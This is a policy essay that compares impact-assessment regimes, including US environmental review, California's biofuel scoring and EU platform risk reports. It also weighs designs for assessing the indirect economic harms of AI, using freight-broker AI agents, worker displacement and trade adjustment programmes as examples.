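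Where a plan exists, a strategic assessment can change what gets built. In 2012 the US Department of the Interior completed one for solar power on public land in six south-western states. It chose 17 zones of about 285,000 acres in total, where solar power would do less harm, and closed about 79 million acres to large solar projects. In 2015 it approved three projects in one Nevada zone after about ten months of review, less than half the usual time. Developers benefited too, since they could rely on work officials had already done.

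Most of the evidence shows more modest results. In surveys of English planners, Riki Thérivel and colleagues found that assessments often led to changes in local plans, but mostly minor ones. In a 2014 study of Danish plans for gravel and sand extraction, Morten Bidstrup and Anne Merrild Hansen found little strategic thinking in the environmental reports. The planners wanted to consider larger questions, such as how much gravel the country needed, but their institutions gave them little room to do so.

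These studies measured whether assessments changed plans, not whether the predictions were right. In 1991 Ralf Buckley checked predictions for single projects by comparing Australian impact statements with later measurements. He put the average accuracy of testable predictions at 44%, and at 33% where the damage turned out worse than predicted. Most such predictions concern things like water quality near a site, which should be easier to forecast than the combined effects of many projects across a region.

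American courts still sometimes enforce agencies' duty to consider cumulative effects. Danko and colleagues describe a 2025 ruling against the Forest Service, which had not discussed the combined effects of two forest restoration projects. But WilmerHale expects such rulings to become rarer, because many agencies' new procedures no longer require a separate analysis of cumulative effects.

### Risk reports from online platforms

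The EU's Digital Services Act applies a duty of this kind to private companies that change their products constantly. Under Article 34, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess "systemic risks" every year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks are the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, children and people's well-being. Companies must consider how the design of their services contributes, including the systems that choose what each user sees.

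These categories cover harm to people who never use the platform. For example, false claims on TikTok can affect a voter without an account by changing how her neighbours vote. Effects that work through prices mostly fall outside the list. If shoppers leave a local clothes shop for the online marketplace Temu, the owner's lost income is not one of the named risks. A newspaper's loss of readers is more likely to count, because fundamental rights include a free and varied press. In September 2025 German media and civil society groups complained to a regulator under the Act that Google's AI summaries were taking visitors away from news sites.

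The company writes the assessment, reduces the risks it finds and pays an outside firm to audit the result. It later publishes a version from which it may remove confidential information. The first reports came out in November 2024, and a coalition of civil society groups that monitors the Act reviewed them in March 2025. The coalition found that the reports concentrated on what users post and contained much less about risks from the platforms' own design. It also found few figures that would let an outsider judge whether the companies' safeguards worked, and little sign that the companies had consulted the people affected.

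One reason is that the Act does not prescribe a method, so a company can rate a risk as low without showing how it would have recognised a high one. Companies also have an incentive to attribute harm to users' behaviour rather than to the platform's design, since changing the design could reduce the time people spend on it. Outside researchers had little access to the data they needed to check the companies' assessments. Rules that took effect in October 2025 let approved researchers request internal data from the companies, so they may be able to question later reports more closely.

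The European Commission can reject an assessment and fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In July 2025 it reached a preliminary finding that Temu had underestimated the risk of illegal products, because its assessment relied on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. A year earlier the Commission had acted against TikTok for failing to submit an assessment before launching an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. TikTok withdrew the rewards in the EU within months. The case was unusually simple because the Commission only had to show that the assessment was missing, not that the app had harmed anyone.

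### How the rules compare

| | Who models the effect | How responsibility is divided | How uncertainty is handled | What a finding triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US environmental review after *Seven County* | The agency, often with the developer's help | The agency may leave out other people's separate projects | The agency may leave out effects it considers too speculative | The agency must consider it but can approve the project |
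| California's fuel standard | The state, with university economists | Every megajoule of the same kind of biofuel carries an equal share | One average from many model runs | A better or worse score, and so a cost or a payment |
| EU biofuel rules | The Commission, from data on land use | By crop, whatever the individual farmer did | A threshold for high risk | A limit, then an end to counting the fuel towards targets |
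| Strategic assessment | The authority that draws up the plan | All projects in the plan together | Comparison of alternatives, often in words | Possible changes to the plan |
| Platform risk reports | The platform, with a paid auditor | Each platform covers its own service | The platform's own ratings of severity and probability | Measures to reduce the risk, and possible fines |

California shows that a regulator can assign an effect to companies without proving which of them caused it. No one can trace a cleared field in Brazil to a particular litre of ethanol, so the state assigns every litre the average emissions from land-use change. This is easier for carbon dioxide than for most harms, because a ton does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the state can add up the tons. Lost votes, dead fish and lost jobs have no such common unit. An average is also unfair to some suppliers,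 because an ethanol plant whose corn comes from unusually productive fields gets the same land-use emissions figure as its competitors.

Leaving out an uncertain effect in practice treats it as zero. Before 2008 many researchers acknowledged that biofuels could cause land-use change but did not count it because it was hard to measure. That implied a value of zero, which is outside the range that Plevin and colleagues considered plausible. California's 30 grams was probably wrong too, but ethanol producers and scientists could see the assumptions behind it and argue for better ones. The Utah railway's opponents could similarly challenge the Board's published estimate of new wells, whereas readers of the first platform reports often had no estimate to dispute.

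The consequences of a finding also affect how carefully people examine it. Ethanol companies had money at stake in each gram of estimated emissions and objected strongly to California's figure, so the state had to defend and revise its model. The dispute produced better data, but the companies also had a reason to press for every assumption that lowered their score. People who might lose if the figure was too low, such as those in poor countries who pay more for food, had no comparable way to take part.

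## Ways to widen an AI impact assessment, and the case against

California's treatment of ethanol shows that a regulator can hold companies responsible for distant effects, and the same could be done with companies that build or use AI. The case for doing so rests on four claims, all open to serious objections: indirect harms are large, assessors can foresee some of them, a system's developer or deployer is able to foresee them, and somebody would act differently as a result.

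### What a wider assessment assumes

The history suggests that indirect harms can be large, but there is rarely a figure for the harm one technology caused. The clearest losses from AI so far are among freelancers whose clients use it instead of hiring them. There is still little evidence that AI has put people out of work as the container did, by exposing them to distant competitors. A sceptic can object that a duty to look for such losses would cost money for an uncertain benefit, but the evidence is thin partly because no company has to collect it.

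Forecasters have foreseen some indirect effects, but they have also predicted losses that never came. The 1974 impact statement for a Wyoming railway correctly forecast a large increase in coal mining. If a government had retrained everyone in the jobs that Alan Blinder listed as highly offshorable, it would have moved many people out of occupations that later grew.

Even if somebody could foresee a harm, the company that has to write the assessment may not be able to. C.H. Robinson, the large American freight broker, studied its own truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026. It reports that shipments had 11% faster "speed to market" on average when AI handled their orders and appointments. A broker can measure what its AI agents do for its customers, but it has no such records for its customers' rivals. A company that predicted its system would empty a warehouse would also give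 its critics evidence against it.

To achieve much, a wider assessment also has to reach someone who can act on its forecast. A broker that foresees the loss of warehouse jobs would probably still install its AI agent, because otherwise a competitor might take its customers. A local government with the same forecast could start retraining the workers or stop setting aside land for more warehouses.

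### Whether losing to a competitor is a harm

A more basic objection is that much of what a wider assessment would find is not harm. Nobody gains from the dead fish when a factory poisons a river, but when a warehouse in a remote town undercuts one at a busy junction, the junction's loss is someone else's saving. In the earlier example, the move cut the cost of storing and delivering a load from $900 to $840. If manufacturers send 10,000 loads a year, they save $600,000, and competition should lead them to pass some of that on to shoppers. The remote town also gains jobs.

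The people who lose their jobs at the junction have also benefited all their lives from similar changes elsewhere. They buy cheap clothes because other people's workshops closed. If every lost customer counted as a harm, any established business could use an impact assessment to obstruct a newcomer, and most people would end up poorer.

This argument works best when losses are small, brief and widely shared, so that everyone gains more as a customer than she loses as a worker. Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, explains that governments usually create adjustment programmes for losses that are "significant, concentrated, and persistent". The places exposed to Chinese imports suffered such losses. Private insurers rarely offer cover against the decline of an occupation. According to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*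 (Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago), most of what displaced workers lose comes from lower pay in their next job, which standard unemployment insurance does not cover.

Suppose 30 people lose their jobs at the junction and each earns $8,000 a year less afterwards, a combined loss of $240,000 a year. The manufacturers could compensate them in full and still be $360,000 better off. The economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out in 1939 that a government could tax those who gain from lower tariffs and compensate those who lose, leaving nobody worse off. But the 30 workers don't benefit from the overall gain unless somebody actually pays them.

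Those who gain may also have their own reasons to pay. In research cited by Leibenluft, Yotam Margalit found that voters in the 2004 US election punished the governing party more for jobs lost to foreign competition than for other job losses. The effect was larger where the government had turned down a greater share of the workers who applied for help.

The objection is therefore a good reason not to let an assessor block a system because it would take someone's customers. But it is a weaker reason to leave those losses out of the assessment, because a government can't decide whether to help people it doesn't know about.

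### Collingridge's dilemma

Timing is another difficulty. In a 1980 book, the technology scholar David Collingridge argued that people can change a technology most easily when it is new, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow", a problem known as Collingridge's dilemma. For example, shipping lines had not agreed on the size of a container in the early 1960s, but a decade later ports had rebuilt their docks around it.

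Genus and Stirling note in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that researchers often cite the dilemma but pay less attention to Collingridge's proposals for dealing with it. He advised choosing technologies that people can correct, keeping alternatives available, and continually looking for mistakes. He also preferred systems of many small units to a few large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. A broker could follow this advice by trying its agent on a few routes first and keeping enough dispatchers to go back to the old method.

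That would protect the broker better than the junction, because the changes that are hard to reverse are in other people's contracts and buildings. The broker can switch its agent off in a day, but a manufacturer that has signed a ten-year lease in the remote town will not return.

Collingridge's dilemma also assumes that the effects eventually become clear. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the tension between knowledge and control is deeper than he described, and cites other scholars who emphasize uncertainty more. The container fits their view, because economists still can't say how many of New York's factory jobs it eliminated.

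However, the dilemma is about controlling the technology. Few people would have wanted to stop the container even if they had known all its effects. They might have wanted to help the people it hurt, which a government can do at any stage.

### Four designs

There are several ways to widen an assessment, and they need different information and reach different people. In the case of the freight broker, they compare as follows:

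| Design | Data needed | Who holds the data | Who would show up | Who could be missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra questions for each system | Where drivers wait and how often trucks leave empty | The broker | Small brokers, motels and diners | Warehouse workers at the junction |
| Assessment of a sector or region | All brokers' loads, warehouse rents and local jobs | Brokers, property companies and governments | Warehouse workers, and towns that gain or lose | Factories outside the sector or region |
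| Monitoring with thresholds | Return loads, overnight stays and job figures | Brokers, local businesses and governments | Towns that lose trade earlier than others | Places that all lose trade at the same time |
| Protection whatever the cause | Earnings before and after a job loss | Tax and benefit agencies | Employees who lose their jobs | Business owners and people abroad |

### More questions for each system

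The simplest change would be to add two questions to the form. The first is who earns a living from the delay or expense that the system removes. For the freight agent, the answer includes small brokers and the diners where drivers wait. The second is what would happen if every competitor installed a similar system. If a broker expected its own agent to reduce the number of trucking customers at a town's motels and diners by 5%, it would then have to report that 20 such agents could leave those businesses with no trucking customers.

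The broker could answer both questions from its own records. But it wouldn't discover that the warehouses might move, because it doesn't know their rents. It would also have an incentive to describe the losses as small. And 20 brokers would each have to do much the same work.

To address the incentive problem, *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) recommends compulsory assessments before developers release a model or companies deploy one on a large scale. The assessor would weigh social benefits against environmental and social harms, and independent reviewers would check what companies report. The paper uses "systemic risks" to mean harms that come mainly from AI's place in the economy and infrastructure, not from the electricity and water it uses. Extra truck traffic caused by cheaper freight would be one example.

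Schön and colleagues also provide a way to trace such a harm. An assessor looks first at underlying conditions, such as weak rules or a market controlled by a few companies, then at mechanisms that amplify the damage, and finally at the damage itself. They built this framework from a research review and six interviews, and have not tested whether it can predict harms. They treat the interviews as illustrations, not as evidence of how common the harms are.

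They also acknowledge that a system's impact depends on how people use it. This makes a general-purpose model hard to assess before release. The broker at least knows which loads its agent will book, but the model's developer would have to consider freight, farming and oil drilling before knowing which customers would use the model or what they would do with it.

### One assessment for a whole sector or region

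A public body could instead study all the brokers together and combine their records with information that no broker has. The warehouse example shows what this would add. If the agent finds a nearby return load for a share *p* of the trucks that deliver from the remote town, the cost per load there is:

cost = $200 storage + $800 delivery − $200 × *p*

The cost at the junction stays at $900, because trucks there can already find loads. The remote town becomes cheaper once *p* passes one half. A public body that knew both rents could calculate this threshold before any warehouse moved, and could warn the junction's local government when the agents were finding loads for 40% of the trucks.

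In the United States much of the necessary data already exists. Brokers must keep a record of each transaction, and since 1980 each party has had the right to see it, according to FreightWaves, a freight news outlet. But many truckers worry that a broker will blacklist them if they ask, according to a carriers' group quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking. In 2024 the trucking regulator proposed making disclosure a clear duty for brokers, and it sent a revised proposal to the White House for review on 27 August 2026, according to CCJ's *Broker transparency proposal heads to OMB* (2026).

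The right to see a record lets a trucker check what a customer paid for one load. An assessor would need millions of these records, and so a separate legal power to collect them. More of them may soon belong to one company, C.H. Robinson, which has the largest dataset in its part of the industry, according to the Journal of Commerce (2025). In October 2026 it agreed to buy its rival RXO for $5.8 billion (BNN Bloomberg, *C.H. Robinson to buy for US$5.8 billion in truck broking expansion*, 2026). A regulator could collect data more easily from one large company than from dozens of small ones, but would have fewer independent sources to compare.

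Assessors also have to decide where the sector or region ends. A study of American trucking might include warehouses but leave out a furniture factory that loses customers when cheaper freight lets a distant competitor sell in its area. A national study would leave out factories abroad, although C.H. Robinson has introduced AI agents for global freight as well, according to The STAT Trade Times' *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (2026).

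*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that such a body could use. It lists research priorities, written after a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and treats forecasting AI's effects on society as a central goal of risk assessment. It suggests analysing trends and data on how people use AI, modelling future effects, and revising the forecasts as new evidence arrives. It also recommends scenario planning and structured ways of combining expert opinions, which are common in fields such as nuclear safety but not yet in AI.

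These methods could be harder to use on an economy than on a reactor. An engineer can list a reactor's parts and ask what happens if each one fails, but the freight assessor has to find out which towns and factories to list. Song and colleagues exclude policy research, so they don't propose who should make the forecasts or what a government should do with them.

### Watching for early signs

Forecasts of size and timing have been poor, so a government might do better to watch for the first losses. Song and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. Acting early may waste effort on a risk that never materialises, while waiting for clear evidence may leave society unprepared. Officials could handle this by agreeing on a threshold for action before anyone has an interest in disputing what evidence is enough.

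A government could track truck drivers' overnight stays in the town where they wait, and offer the town help if stays fall more than 15% below those in similar towns. Each broker's agent removes 5% of the drivers, so the town would cross the threshold when the fourth of the 20 brokers installed one. Local businesses would already have lost a fifth of their trucking customers, but they would have some warning before losing the rest.

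Comparing a town with similar towns avoids false alarms when freight is weak everywhere. But if brokers across the country install agents at the same time, all the towns lose drivers together and none falls behind the others, so the threshold would not be crossed even when the harm was most widespread. A second threshold based on the share of trucks that find a return load would avoid this problem, although brokers would have to supply the data.

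The easiest numbers to find mostly concern direct effects. C.H. Robinson's workforce fell 19%, from about 14,990 in early 2024 to 12,085 in late 2025, according to FreightWaves' *Headcount falls at C.H. Robinson as automation, AI reshape brokerage*. Its executives credit productivity rather than low freight volumes, though demand was also weak throughout. The chief executive told Fortune (2026) that AI agents now do tracking, scheduling and quoting that once took hundreds of people. This evidence doesn't show whether businesses outside the sector, such as motorway diners, are losing customers.

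The usage data that AI developers publish have a similar gap. Song and colleagues suggest that policymakers could benefit from information such as Anthropic's research on which professions use its models. Such data might show brokers starting to use AI agents well before the change appeared in official statistics. But each developer has data only on its own customers and chooses what to publish, and the people most like the garment worker are not customers of any developer.

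Workers' own requests for help can fill part of this gap, because nobody has to predict who will lose. The United States used to collect and investigate such requests through Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. The Department of Labor's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025) lists 1,147 petitions on behalf of 192,296 workers that officials could not investigate because Congress had let the programme lapse in 2022. The petitions cover workers at several freight companies and 30 at Truckstop.com, a site where brokers and truckers find each other. The petitioners alleged losses from trade, and their petitions are not evidence of harm from AI, but a similar system for all job losses could have shown officials where to look. The department has since shut down the public database of petitions.

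### Protection whatever the cause

A government could also avoid much of the forecasting problem by helping people after a loss, whatever caused it. Most past programmes have been narrower, and two of them show who gets left out.

On the American West Coast, dock employers and the longshoremen's union reached an agreement in 1960, six years before international container services began. Under the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960), employers could introduce labour-saving machines and stop hiring men they didn't need. In return they would pay $5 million a year for five and a half years into a fund that already held $1.5 million, making $29 million in all. The fund would guarantee minimum weekly pay if new methods reduced the available work, and provide other benefits such as early retirement.

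The agreement shows that foresight can change what happens to people, at least when they can bargain. The union could resist the machines, so employers had a reason to pay for its consent. But the benefits went only to "present fully registered" longshoremen and clerks, and the pay guarantee did not cover work lost to an economic downturn.

Weir (1967), in *B Men and Automation*, gives a hostile account of the results. Eligible men with 25 years' service could retire at 65 with a $7,900 bonus. The fund paid nothing to casual workers, to younger men who became full union members after 1960, or to the "B men", regular dockworkers who paid union dues but could not vote and did the heavy jobs that full members turned down. By Weir's account, these groups moved almost half the cargo that paid for the fund. He acknowledges that there had been no widespread unemployment, mainly because of war shipments,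 so the pay guarantee had not yet faced a severe test. People outside the docks had no claim on the fund.

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), which Congress created in 1962, was meant for workers outside the ports. A New York machinist who lost her job to imports could apply, but she had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause. Leibenluft reports that officials approved none of the 26 applications they received in at least the first six years. They approved the first in November 1969. After Congress loosened the rules in 1974, the government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. The approval rate then fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years, when the Reagan administration became stricter.

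Service workers could not qualify for Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) until 2009. When Congress let the broader rules lapse in 2021, about 23,000 production workers lost eligibility because their employers had moved work to countries without a US free-trade agreement, including China. The programme had also missed most of the workers it was meant to help when imports from China surged in the early 2000s. By one estimate that Leibenluft cites, Chinese imports eliminated as many as 2 million jobs, but TAA covered only about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training.

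Studies disagree about whether TAA helped the workers it reached. In *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (2012), Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, partly because people earned less while training. They followed participants for only four years, which included the Great Recession. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2022), Benjamin Hyman used 20 years of earnings data to compare workers whose cases happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose cases went to strict ones. According to Leibenluft, an earlier version of the study found that participants earned about $50,000 more over ten years, although they gave up about $10,000 during training. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because the choice of investigator had little to do with a worker's prospects. The longer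 period also gave the training time to raise earnings.

TAA also offered wage insurance, which pays older workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. Hyman and two colleagues compared people just above and just below the minimum age of 50. Eligible workers earned $18,000 more over four years, and the scheme brought in more revenue than it cost. TAA therefore seems to have failed more by reaching too few workers than by giving them poor help.

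Proving the cause of a loss would be even harder with AI. Suppose a 52-year-old warehouse worker at the junction loses a job that paid $45,000 a year and finds one that pays $37,000. Wage insurance that covered half the difference would pay her $4,000 a year, and she could prove her loss with two payslips. If the scheme covered only losses caused by AI, she would also have to show that brokers' agents had made deliveries from the remote town cheaper and that her employer's customers had left for that reason.

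The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed extending Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to job losses from technology and changes in government policy. For automation, officials would rely partly on a list of affected occupations, which could easily include dispatchers and leave out warehouse workers. Rep. Linda Sánchez's *TAA Modernization Act* (2026) would instead revive and update the trade programme. Leibenluft suggests making most help available to all displaced workers, with extra support for those who face unusual difficulties. Universal help would cost more, and some of the money would go to people who would soon have found good jobs without it.

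Helping people after they are harmed can also become an excuse for not preventing the harm. American unions called TAA "burial insurance" because it paid people after their jobs had gone, and Leibenluft argues that politicians used it to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the losses. A scheme based on employment would also exclude the owner of the diner, who is self-employed, and it would not cover people abroad. If freight agents and translation software help a Polish furniture maker take a Brazilian rival's customers, neither Poland nor the company that made the software would owe the Brazilian anything.
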